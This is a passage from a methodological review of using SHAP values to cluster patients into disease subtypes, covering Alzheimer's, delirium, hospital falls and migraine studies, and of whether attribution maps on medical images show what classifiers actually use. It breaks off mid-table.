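Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the two scores may test different aspects of cognition, so the best treatment may differ between the groups. In their 2026 paper, they suggest that one group might respond better to treatments aimed at the areas the CDR covers, and the other to treatments aimed at those the MMSE covers.

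For this to be true, the patients would have to differ in their impairments, not only in which score the model used to classify them, and the SHAP values don't establish that they do. The two tests also overlap, since both assess memory. ADNI does not assign treatments, so its records can't directly show whether one group benefits more from a particular treatment.

### Scores that help to define the diagnosis

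A more basic problem is that ADNI uses both scores to assign volunteers to groups. The protocol for ADNI's second phase gives the score limits for mild Alzheimer's disease and for the later stage of mild impairment, and ADNI uses the same limits for the earlier stage as for the later one. Mayo Clinic's *Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative 3 (ADNI3) Protocol* lists the limits for normal cognition.

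| Group at enrolment | MMSE | Overall CDR | Other requirements include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 24–30 | 0 | normal delayed recall of a story |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 24–30 | 0.5 | poor delayed recall, no dementia |
| Mild Alzheimer's disease | 20–26 | 0.5 or 1 | clinical criteria for probable Alzheimer's |

With a few permitted exceptions, ADNI's enrolment rules allow a new volunteer with an MMSE score of 22 only into the Alzheimer's group and bar one with a score of 28 from it. An overall CDR of 0 means normal cognition, and a CDR of 1 means Alzheimer's. The model's CDR feature is the sum of the six ratings behind the overall CDR, so the model could classify many patients correctly just by learning the enrolment rules.

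The results fit this explanation. The CDR was the most influential feature, and delayed recall and the MMSE were both among the next three. In the 2026 analysis, a single decision tree was 92% accurate, almost as accurate as XGBoost (93%), as one would expect if a few cut-offs on test scores determined most of the diagnoses. The circularity isn't complete, because the Alzheimer's group must also meet clinical criteria, and a diagnosis at a later visit need not follow the enrolment limits. But 93% accuracy is much less impressive when the features include tests used to make the diagnosis.

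The enrolment rules could even produce the two Alzheimer's clusters. An overall CDR of 1 rules out the other two groups, so the model can classify these patients from the CDR alone. A CDR of 0.5 is compatible with either mild impairment or Alzheimer's, so classifying these patients takes other evidence, such as a low MMSE score. Two clusters would then appear even if all the patients had the same disease. Comparing overall CDR between the two clusters would be a simple check.

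Lin and Fukuyama's conclusion about mild impairment has the same weakness. They found two clusters of patients with this diagnosis. One also included a few people with normal cognition, and the other included a few with Alzheimer's. The clusters differed mainly in the CDR, which Lin and Fukuyama infer is a good indicator of Alzheimer's risk. But the model predicted a diagnosis that the CDR had helped to define, not who would later get worse. ADNI follows its volunteers over time, so researchers could check how many people in each cluster later develop Alzheimer's.

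Researchers could also train the model without the CDR, the MMSE and the delayed-recall score, leaving features such as brain measurements and genes. If similar clusters appeared, the enrolment rules would be a less likely explanation for them. The model's accuracy would probably be lower but more informative.

### How two correlated scores trade credit

Even without circularity, a tree model can split similar patients into separate groups when two features carry much of the same information. XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Suppose the first tree adds 3 to the log-odds of Alzheimer's for everyone with an abnormal CDR. Some patients with the disease have a normal CDR but an abnormal MMSE score, and the second tree adds 3 for them. It adds nothing for patients with an abnormal CDR, because the first tree has already raised their log-odds.

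The model therefore adds 3 if either score is abnormal. The SHAP values below use a background patient whose scores are both normal.

| Abnormal scores | Log-odds added | SHAP value of CDR | SHAP value of MMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDR only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| MMSE only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| both | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three patients have the same prediction, but the first two are 4.24 apart in their SHAP vectors. Suppose both tests measure the severity of one disease, with some error. Two equally ill patients might both be close to the cut-offs. One has a bad day and does poorly on the MMSE, while the other has a care partner who describes every difficulty in detail. Clustering would put them in different groups, although they differ only in measurement error.

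Lin and Fukuyama observe that the MMSE makes up for the weak contribution of the CDR in Cluster 5. The same happens in this example, and it would be a mistake to treat the two patients differently because of it. Conditional SHAP would bring their vectors closer together but would no longer show clearly which score the model had used.

### The 2026 reanalysis

When Lin and Fukuyama reanalysed the records in 2026, XGBoost's SHAP vectors formed two Alzheimer's clusters instead of three, and the contrast between the clusters was smaller. These are the average SHAP values for each diagnosis.

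| Feature and diagnosis | Cluster 1 | Cluster 6 |
|---|---|---|
| CDR, normal cognition | −2.03 | −2.03 |
| CDR, mild impairment | −0.19 | 0.59 |
| CDR, Alzheimer's | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| MMSE, normal cognition | 0 | 0 |
| MMSE, mild impairment | −0.87 | −0.02 |
| MMSE, Alzheimer's | 0.84 | 0.31 |

Lin and Fukuyama conclude that the CDR was more influential in Cluster 6 and the MMSE in Cluster 1, and the values for Alzheimer's alone seem to support this. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the three diagnoses' scores, so the CDR's support for Alzheimer's over mild impairment is its value for Alzheimer's minus its value for mild impairment. This difference is 0.58 − (−0.19) = 0.77 in Cluster 1 and 0.97 − 0.59 = 0.38 in Cluster 6. By this measure, the CDR was about twice as influential in Cluster 1 as in Cluster 6, contrary to their conclusion.

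The correction for flattened SHAP vectors described earlier subtracts each feature's average SHAP value over the three diagnoses. After this correction, the CDR contributes 1.13 towards Alzheimer's in both clusters, while the MMSE contributes 0.85 in Cluster 1 and 0.21 in Cluster 6. The model did use the MMSE differently in the two clusters, but little remains of the contrast between a CDR group and an MMSE group that the treatment hypothesis depends on.

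The groups also depended on the choice of model. Lin and Fukuyama marked the XGBoost clusters on the plot of the neural network's SHAP vectors, which showed the continuous progression described earlier. The members of each cluster were still near one another, but there were no longer gaps between the clusters. The clusters could therefore be neighbouring sections of a continuum that XGBoost had divided.

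The comparison is hard to interpret because the two models were trained on different sets of patients. The neural network could not handle missing data, so it used only the 737 patients with complete records, about 515 of them for training, while XGBoost trained on about 1,700. The patients with complete records may also differ from the others. Because XGBoost accepts incomplete records, some of its clusters might reflect which tests a patient had missed. Training both models on the same 737 patients would help to separate these explanations. We can't tell from accuracy which model's clusters are right, since the neural network classified 91% of its test patients correctly and XGBoost 93%.

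### Stable clusters of delirium patients

After testing their method on simulated patients, Zheng and colleagues applied it to delirium, a sudden confusion that is common after surgery. They used the records of 3,118 patients aged 65 or over who spent at least 24 hours in intensive care at one hospital between 2017 and 2022. A patient counted as having delirium if their score on a standard checklist exceeded 3 at any time during a week in intensive care. The 587 features summarised measurements from before, during and after the operation.

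Their best model, a gradient-boosting classifier, had an AUROC of 0.743. It assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with delirium than to a randomly chosen patient without it about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore missed much of what distinguishes the two groups, which limits the subtypes that its SHAP values can reveal.

Zheng and colleagues divided the SHAP vectors into four clusters, a number they chose using quantitative measures and physicians' advice. They describe three of the clusters as possible types of delirium. In the first, a low count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, raised the predicted risk, and the sedative dexmedetomidine was associated with a lower one. In the second, breathing rate and blood pressure were more important. Almost everyone in the third had dementia.

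Zheng and colleagues consider the dementia cluster strong support for their approach, because dementia is a well-known risk factor for delirium. The cluster does suggest that the model learned something real, but it doesn't show that these patients have a distinct type of delirium. If dementia has a large effect on a model's predictions, patients with dementia will share a large SHAP value for it, and a clustering algorithm can easily group them. Sorting the records by whether the patient had dementia would produce nearly the same group.

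To test stability, Zheng and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds and data splits. They clustered the patients again for each model and matched the new clusters to those of the best model as closely as possible. The median agreement was over 88%, so in a typical comparison fewer than about 375 of the 3,118 patients changed cluster.

This is good evidence that the clusters do not depend on one lucky training run, although the percentage is not corrected for chance. With four clusters of equal size, unrelated groupings would agree on about 25% of patients by chance. If one cluster held 70% of the patients and the others 10% each, chance agreement would be about 52%.

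Clusters can be stable without being types of disease. All ten models were trained on data from one hospital, so its patient mix and recording habits could produce the same clusters every time. In the Alzheimer's data, the same enrolment limits would apply to every resample, so clusters caused by those limits could be perfectly stable.

Zheng and colleagues also examined how the clusters changed over the hospital stay. The second cluster was distinct early on, while the first and third separated only at later stages. The researchers interpret this as a change in the patients' risks. But dementia normally precedes the operation, so it is odd that the dementia cluster was not distinct from the start. Each stage had its own model and features, and the later separation may partly reflect how the SHAP values were spread across the features in each model.

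### Hospital falls: applying clusters to new patients

A stronger design fixes the clusters first and then applies them to patients who weren't used to create them. In *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues (2026) did this for falls at a large German university hospital. Their data covered 932,102 patients, of whom 10,443 fell. They trained an ensemble of models on 80% of the patients and kept the other 20% for testing.

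They clustered the SHAP vectors of 3,016 patients from the training data who had fallen and whose risk the model had recognised. They used k-means with nine clusters. When they repeated the clustering on 100 resamples, the groupings agreed well, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.86. They acknowledge that nine was a practical choice, since seven clusters were more stable and some other measures kept improving with more than nine.

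In the test data, the model raised an alert for 9,139 patients with a predicted risk of at least 8%. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues assigned each patient to the nearest SHAP cluster centre and counted the falls. The share who fell ranged from 12.5% to 45.0% across clusters, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. When the researchers clustered the raw features with five other methods, the gap was 7 to 11 points.

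The wide range depends heavily on two small clusters. One had 140 patients and a rate of 45.0%, and the other had 113 patients and the next highest rate, 24.8%. The other seven clusters contained 97% of the patients, and their rates ranged only from 12.5% to 18.8%. The study excluded clusters with less than 1% of the patients from the comparison, and these two were just above that limit.

The SHAP clusters also had an advantage over the raw clusters because clustering SHAP values partly groups patients by predicted risk. If the predictions are any good, the clusters will have different fall rates. A cluster's observed fall rate differed from its mean predicted risk by only 1.7 percentage points on average, weighted by cluster size, so the risk score alone accounts for much of the difference between clusters. Dividing the patients into nine groups by predicted risk would have been a harder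 comparison, and might have separated the fall rates just as well.

The clusters are more interesting when they have similar risk but different drivers. In one cluster of 1,466 patients, 13.8% fell, and the main drivers included rehabilitation and physical therapy. In another of 1,394, 13.6% fell, but complex treatments and cancer therapy were more important. A risk score would treat these patients alike. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues suggest that nurses might review mobility in the first group, and fatigue, weakness and nerve damage from treatment in the second. They used international guidelines to match these suggestions to the clusters, but did not test whether following the suggestions prevents falls.

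The main model used each faller's records up to the first fall, but everyone else's up to the end of the hospital stay. A nurse has much less information on a patient's first day. When the researchers trained a model on only the first 24 hours of each admission, the AUROC dropped from 0.946 to 0.798. The nine clusters came from the main model, so a hospital that wanted to use them early in a stay would first have to check whether the 24-hour model produces similar clusters.

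### Migraine: comparing SHAP clusters with raw clusters

A much smaller study, *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes*, examined 171 women with migraine in Hong Kong. An XGBoost model predicted the volume of their white matter hyperintensities, which are bright areas on a brain scan. In the general population, these are associated with a higher risk of stroke and dementia. K-means then divided the women's SHAP vectors into three clusters.

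| Cluster | Women | Median age | Mean volume (mL) | Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-dominant | 16 | 57.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Cumulative risk | 59 | 62.0 | 2.36 | 0.77 |
| Migraine-dominant | 96 | 43.0 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The last column shows how stable each cluster was over 1,000 resamples of the women. The Jaccard coefficient is the number of women in both versions of a cluster divided by the number in either. If both versions had 100 members, a coefficient of 0.58 would mean that they shared about 73. The largest cluster was thus the least stable, and a substantial part of its membership depended on which women were in the sample.

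The model was also weak. It explained 22% of the variation in volume, but the researchers had selected its features using all 171 women. When they repeated the selection within each training set, the figure fell to 10%. SHAP values divide the whole prediction among the features, including the part that comes from fitting noise, so clusters from a weak model should be trusted less.

The researchers tested whether the SHAP clusters merely reflected age by reclustering the 87 women aged 38 to 60. The new groups closely matched the original ones (adjusted Rand index 0.92), so age differences across the whole sample cannot be the only explanation. The researchers also formed three clusters from the raw values of age, attack frequency, attack duration and pain intensity. These barely matched the SHAP clusters (0.07). Dividing the women at the median age and median severity gave somewhat better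 agreement (0.29).

The low agreement shows that SHAP-based clustering produced different groups from clustering those four raw features, but not that it produced better ones. A random grouping would also have had an index near 0. The comparison left out several features that the model used, including blood pressure and household income, the model's second most important feature. These omissions may explain some of the disagreement. Clustering the raw values of all ten features in the model would be a fairer test of what the SHAP values add.

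The researchers call the clusters hypotheses, and say that nobody has tested whether the clusters add anything to a simple division by age and severity. The large difference in volume between the clusters isn't independent support for them, because the model had learned to predict volume.

### What would show that a cluster is a disease subtype

**Replication at another site.** Clusters that come from one hospital's recording habits should be less likely to reappear elsewhere. Bi, Åkerstedt and colleagues (2026) tested whether clusters reappear across sites, using people from the general population, in *Prediction of cognitive performance by demographics, sleep, and brain morphometry*. They trained models on 845 people in Greifswald, Germany, to predict scores on two cognitive tests. They then clustered the SHAP vectors and described each cluster by rules on the original features, so they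 could look for the same groups at other sites.

For the Stroop test, which measures how well people ignore distracting information, Greifswald had four clusters. Two reappeared in Liège and one in San Diego. For memory, three of six clusters reappeared in Stockholm, which had only 48 participants. Bi and colleagues note that the sites differed in age, sex and the tests they used, so a missing cluster may only mean that a site had few people of that kind.

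Even a match is fairly weak evidence here, because a rule about age and sex will pick out some people at any site where such people live, whether or not they form a natural group. A more demanding test would train a new model at the second site, cluster its SHAP values without using the old rules, and compare the two groupings on the same people. Bi and colleagues describe their clusters as recurring patterns in the model's decisions, not as biological subtypes. This seems right, especially since differences in sleep helped to distinguish the memory clusters even though adding sleep measurements to age, sex, weight and depression scores did not significantly improve the predictions.

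A subtype should predict an outcome that was neither a feature of the model nor its label. For the Alzheimer's clusters, this could be how quickly patients decline over the next few years, or what a pathologist finds in the brain after death. The patients being compared should have similar predicted risk or severity at the start. Otherwise, a cluster of sicker patients will have worse outcomes for that reason alone. The falls study had new patients but used the outcome the model had learned to predict, so it met only part of this requirement.

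**Different responses to treatment.** If doctors are to choose treatments by cluster, the most important test is whether the benefit of treatment differs between clusters. A difference in outcomes does not show this. Suppose patients in cluster A improve by 6 points on a drug and 4 on a placebo, while those in cluster B improve by 3 and 1. Patients in cluster A do better, but the drug adds 2 points in both clusters, so knowing a patient's cluster would not help a doctor decide whether to prescribe it. The most reliable way to test for a difference in benefit is a randomised trial in which researchers assign patients to clusters before treatment begins.

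With two clusters of equal size, such a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect a 2-point difference in benefit between them as to detect an overall benefit of 2 points. The Alzheimer's, delirium, falls and migraine studies did not test whether their clusters respond differently to treatment. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Rodríguez-Belenguer and others that came closer to such a test, using SHAP values to find groups of blood-cancer patients who responded very differently to COVID-19 vaccines. That could help identify people who need extra protection, but doctors choosing between vaccines would also need to know how each group responds to the alternatives.

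The migraine researchers may be able to run such a test, because the 171 women in their study are taking part in two ongoing randomised trials and had their brain scans before treatment. They could use each woman's baseline SHAP values to assign her to a cluster, then compare treatment effects between clusters when the trials end. But the age-dominant cluster has just 16 women, so they could detect only a very large difference.

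## Whether attribution maps on medical images show what the classifier uses

In a table of patient records, every feature has a name and means the same thing for every patient. But a brain scan of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, and the same pixel can show a tumour in one patient and healthy tissue in another. Attribution methods therefore usually present their results as a map, with colours laid over the image to show which areas the method credits for the classifier's output. A map that misrepresents the classifier may look the same as an accurate map of a classifier that relies on the wrong part of the image.

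### What counts as a feature, and what replaces it

The smallest feature in an image is a single pixel. Gradient SHAP, an approximation for neural networks, estimates a value for each pixel from the slope of the network's output at random points between the image and one or more reference images. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that SHAP maps of raw pixels can look noisy or biologically implausible. It recommends using features that mean something to a pathologist, such as cells, glands or regions of tissue.

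SHAP can also treat regions of an image as features. Kernel SHAP can divide the image into segments and treat each one as present or absent. Another version uses Owen values, which divide the credit first among large blocks of the image and then among the smaller blocks inside them. In both cases, the map can't show detail finer than the smallest region.

Radiomic features are measurements of an outlined part of the image, such as a tumour's volume, average brightness or texture. One measure of shape is compactness, $4\pi A/p^2$, where $A$ is the area and $p$ the perimeter. It is 1 for a circle, about 0.79 for a square and close to 0 for a very ragged outline. A classifier trained on radiomic features takes a table as input, so each SHAP value again belongs to a named feature.

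If the features are pixels or regions, the software has to replace the absent ones with something. Suppose a classifier's score is the average brightness of one region, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that brightness is 0.8 in the image being explained. The region's SHAP value is then 0.8 minus the brightness of the replacement.

| Replacement for the region | Its average brightness | SHAP value of the region |
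|---|---|---|
| black | 0 | 0.8 |
| the same region, slightly blurred | 0.8 | 0 |
| artificial healthy tissue | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| the same place in another patient's scan | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If a classifier uses only the average brightness of a region, slightly blurring the region hardly changes that brightness, so the region gets no credit. Replacing regions with black fails when the classifier relies on dark cavities, because a cavity that is already black doesn't change and so gets no credit. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* that black isn't neutral in brain scans either, because it normally represents the space outside the brain.

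Inpainting replaces a region with artificial tissue that fits its surroundings. This resembles conditional SHAP and avoids images that no scanner would produce. But if the surroundings suggest a tumour, inpainting may draw the tumour back in, and the region will then get too little credit. Filling the region from other patients' scans corresponds to interventional SHAP and can produce impossible anatomy where the two scans meet.

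Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, ran SHAP on brain scans, blurring the regions it treated as absent. They found no single best blur setting. Changing the setting could change the map, and some settings produced an empty one.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

The most obvious test is whether the map highlights the lesion. Blake and colleagues ran this test on scans from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. A radiologist had outlined the tumours, and a neural network classified each image by whether it showed a tumour. The researchers compared five explanation methods on the 1,252 tumour images that the network classified correctly.

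They measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the sum of their two areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. They also counted how many separate regions each map highlighted.

| Method | Average Dice coefficient | Average number of separate areas |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 9.1 |
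| SHAP | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 2.6 |

Grad-CAM uses the activity and gradients in a network's last convolutional layer, RISE hides random parts of the image, and ReX searches for a small area that is enough to produce the prediction. SHAP usually found the tumour but also highlighted many areas far from it. If a SHAP map and an outline were the same size, a coefficient of 0.27 would mean that 27% of each overlapped the other.

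The comparison may favour ReX. To turn SHAP's heat maps into areas, Blake and colleagues added the highest-ranked pixels until those pixels alone made the network classify the image as showing a tumour. ReX builds its explanations in a similar way. Chockler also helped develop ReX. Blake and colleagues used mostly default settings, so SHAP might do better with a different blur.

Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan tested Kernel SHAP, LIME and RISE on mammograms in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*. Their network distinguished benign from malignant tumours with 96% accuracy, but on only 56 test images. On average, each pair of methods shared 20% to 30% of their most important pixels, and all three shared less than 10%. Two radiologists then scored the explanations of ten images from 0 to 3, where 3 meant complete agreement with their own opinion, and neither gave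 any explanation a 3.

Other methods also often miss the lesion. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes a mammography study in which the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the lesion only 41% of the time. Two related methods scored 30% and 35%. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Saporta and colleagues in which seven methods, including Grad-CAM, all located abnormalities on chest X-rays significantly worse than radiologists did. These results are about saliency maps, a broad term for maps of what influenced a network, and they don't show how SHAP would have scored.

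A map can get a low score even if it correctly shows what the classifier used, because the outline shows where the disease is. Blake and colleagues noticed that their network seemed to treat eyeballs as signs of cancer. If it did, a map that highlighted an eyeball would be accurate but get a lower score. A tumour can also push other parts of the brain out of place, so a classifier could detect it from a change well outside the outline.

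The outline may be wrong or incomplete. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) argue in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* that experts can overlook features that a network has found, or mark features that have nothing to do with the disease. A high score also doesn't prove that the map is right, because a method that highlights bright objects will find bright tumours whatever the classifier does.

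The 2026 review in radiology calls an explanation plausible if it matches clinical expectations and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. Comparing maps with outlines measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers need to know what the classifier used.

### Planting an artefact in X-rays

One way to test whether attribution maps show what a classifier uses is to plant a shortcut in its training images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they used stripes or a blurred background instead.

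They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. A network counted as relying on the tag if adding the tag to other images switched the prediction to the tagged class more than 85% of the time. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%. They tested four gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients. None was SHAP, although Integrated Gradients is complete in the same sense.

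They compared the maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for Integrated Gradients on the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tagged image: its map and an ideal map of the tag | 0.67 |
| Normal network, tagged image: its map and the same ideal map | 0.46 |
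| Untagged image: the maps of the two networks | 0.35 |

The first result is encouraging, since the map highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. The second is a false alarm, because the map also partly highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not be sure that the network was faulty.

The third comparison represents an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. The score of 0.35 is weak support for this, because by their own scale the two networks' maps were not very similar. But an engineer would normally have no second network for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The methods also had trouble with the blurred background, even in images that contained it.

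In a second experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. People who saw no explanation gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. The median was 3 among people who saw maps from SmoothGrad, one of the four methods, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

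*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unsuspected shortcuts. Even so, an engineer who uses maps to look for shortcuts should include images from different hospitals and scanners, since a map can show a tag only if the image contains it.

### Planting lesions in brain scans

Oliveira and colleagues tested a version of SHAP on brain scans with planted lesions. They took scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five white spots to each slice. The spots were round in one class (compactness above 0.8) and irregular in the other (compactness below 0.4). Most of the networks distinguished the two classes with over 90% accuracy.

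The researchers applied Gradient SHAP, with a black reference image, and several related methods to 2,371 images that all the networks had classified correctly. For each image, they took as many of the map's strongest pixels as there were lesion pixels and measured what share fell inside the lesions. For every method, individual maps ranged from very good to very poor. So even when a method does well on average and the prediction is correct, a doctor can't assume that the map for a particular patient is accurate.

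Networks first trained on everyday photographs were more accurate than those first trained on brain scans, but among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans had better maps.

White spots may be too easy a test. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attribution methods highlight what a network has learned or just whatever stands out. They trained networks on three versions of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

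The networks trained on the first version used the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar images, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If Gradient SHAP shows what a network has learned, it should have assigned the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

It did not. In all three cases, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. For Gradient SHAP, the watermark's presence explained 63% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the network had learned from the first or the second version explained only 2%. The other four methods gave similar results.

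Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and retrained the networks, which were about as accurate as before. The pictures looked the same, but now Gradient SHAP gave the area less importance when the watermark was present. This could happen if the reference image was all zeros, because bright pixels are far from zero in the original coding and close to zero in the reversed one.

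Some of the attribution to the watermark may still have been correct. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on images where most dogs had a watermark, so the watermark affected their outputs. Networks trained on the second version may also have used the watermark as a suppressor variable, subtracting it from the animal behind it. But the maps would still be little help to someone looking for shortcuts, because they hardly differed between a network that would fail when the watermark's distribution changed and one that would not.

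This experiment used photographs, one type of network and default settings, so its percentages do not apply directly to medical images. But it casts doubt on tests with artificial lesions, because a method that favours bright spots will score well on those tests without showing what the network learned.

### A test without altered images

Siegel and colleagues avoided this problem by changing what the network predicted and leaving the images alone. They used brain scans of about 45,000 people in the UK Biobank. In one task, the network predicted a measurement of a single part of the brain, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. Normally a network could estimate this volume from other regions, because people with large heads tend to have large brain structures. The researchers therefore removed the part of the measurement that could be predicted from the rest of the brain, and trained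 the network on what was left.

When the researchers erased the target region from the scans, the network's predictions became almost useless, so they conclude that any credit outside the region must be an error in the map. This doesn't quite follow, because the network has to predict how large the caudate nucleus is compared with what the rest of the brain would suggest, and it may use the rest of the brain to make that comparison. Those other regions would then be suppressors, and some credit for them could be correct.

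The methods still differed widely. Grad-CAM often failed to find the right region, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network, highlighted large areas irrelevant to the task. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, including on real white matter lesions that differed from person to person. On everyday photographs, however, SmoothGrad did worse than the other two, so a method's success on photographs is a poor reason to trust it on brain scans.

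Siegel and colleagues did not test SHAP. The closest method they tested was DeepLIFT, which Lundberg and Lee adapted to create Deep SHAP. Siegel and colleagues count DeepLIFT among the more reliable methods but prefer SmoothGrad, which needs no reference image. They used the average brain scan as the reference for DeepLIFT because a large set of real scans would have taken too much computing time, but they consider this choice hard to justify.

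No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested SHAP on medical images where the right answer was known. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) compared 11 existing attribution methods on models that answer questions about chest X-rays and found none that was consistently faithful. This is a reason for caution about attribution in general, but it doesn't establish whether SHAP is faithful.

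### Real shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Hospitals need to find real shortcuts, not just those planted for testing. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) investigated networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The study supports using saliency maps together with other evidence, as it did, but it did not test SHAP.

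They first copied the way other researchers had trained such networks. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific publications and other online sources. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources, even in how the images were cropped, as a shortcut.

The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. A difference in how visible the disease was could not explain the loss, because it also occurred in networks tested only on COVID-19 cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

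The saliency maps suggested what the shortcuts were. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues tested these suggestions by editing the images. When they swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of COVID-19 images and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests the networks used the patient's position.

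They also trained a second kind of network to alter each X-ray until it looked as if it came from the other group. It changed the markers and edges of the images, but also the lungs, in the way COVID-19 would. The classifiers could therefore have learned some real signs of the disease as well as the shortcuts.

The edits are the strongest evidence about the classifiers, because they show directly that changing a marker changes the prediction. The maps were useful mainly for deciding what to edit. The test on Spanish X-rays showed that something was wrong, but not what. It could also have missed shortcuts that work in both places. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both sets of images, and a classifier could use this if COVID-19 was more common in the same sex in both.

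### A map shows where, not what

Even a perfect map would leave open which property of a lesion the classifier uses. Suppose a scan shows a bright, irregular lesion. One classifier outputs 1 (cancer) if the lesion is bright, and another outputs 1 if it is irregular.

| Lesion | Classifier that uses brightness | Classifier that uses shape |
|---|---|---|
| bright and irregular | 1 | 1 |
| bright and round | 1 | 0 |
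| dim and irregular | 0 | 1 |
| replaced by healthy tissue | 0 | 0 |

If SHAP treats the lesion as one region and replaces it with healthy tissue, the lesion's SHAP value is 1 for both classifiers. Their maps are therefore identical, even though the classifiers would disagree about a patient with a bright, round lesion. Two images with similar maps may have received the same prediction for different reasons, which limits what clusters of maps can show. To find out which feature a classifier uses, one can change only the lesion's shape or only its brightness and run the classifier again, as in the second and third rows of the table.

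According to the 2026 radiology review, some classifiers detect a collapsed lung through a shortcut, the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. The drain is usually on the same side as the collapsed lung, so a coarse map could look medically sensible whether the classifier uses the lung or the drain.

Some shortcuts have no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that images with and without COVID-19 in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, differed in sharpness and contrast. The researchers trained networks to detect one specific shortcut, then checked whether those networks could separate the two groups. The networks could not do so in three collections assembled by medical professionals. A classifier that relied on sharpness might produce a map that highlighted the ribs or the edges of the lungs, and a radiologist would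 have no reason to suspect blurring. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes even less visible cues, including signs of a patient's race that networks can detect but human experts cannot see.

Radiomic features can show which property of a region a classifier uses, as well as where the region is. If brightness and compactness are separate columns in a table, interventional SHAP gives no credit to one that the classifier doesn't use. However, this only explains classifiers that take those measurements as inputs. If a radiomic model were trained to imitate an image classifier, SHAP would explain the imitation, and the original might use something that nobody measured. Radiomic features are also often correlated, as volume and surface area are, so SHAP's difficulties with correlated features apply here too. And because the measurements depend on where someone draws the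 outline, two radiologists could get different SHAP values for the same tumour.

Another approach, called TCAV, tests for a concept that a doctor would recognise, such as a spiky edge on a lung nodule. It compares the network's internal activity for examples with and without the concept, then measures how often moving that activity towards the concept raises the score for a class. In Adebayo and colleagues' user study, people who had been warned about possible shortcuts rejected the faulty classifier only when they had TCAV's results.

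Concept methods can also be wrong about what a network has learned. *ICON decomposition* (2026) tested this on skin-cancer images by adding a picture of a microscope lens to some of the training images. The researchers then examined the network on images where a timestamp often appeared with the lens, although no training image had contained one. Concept activation vectors, on which TCAV is based, still flagged the timestamp. The researchers' own method correctly gave it almost no importance.

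## Clustering explanations of medical images

SHAP-based clustering compares samples feature by feature. If the features are pixels or regions of an image, it compares images position by position, but the same sign of disease can appear in different positions.

Suppose a network adds 2 to the log-odds of disease for a nodule anywhere in the lungs. It has also learned a shortcut and adds 2 for a chest drain. The software divides each X-ray into four regions and gives these SHAP values.

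| Patient | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
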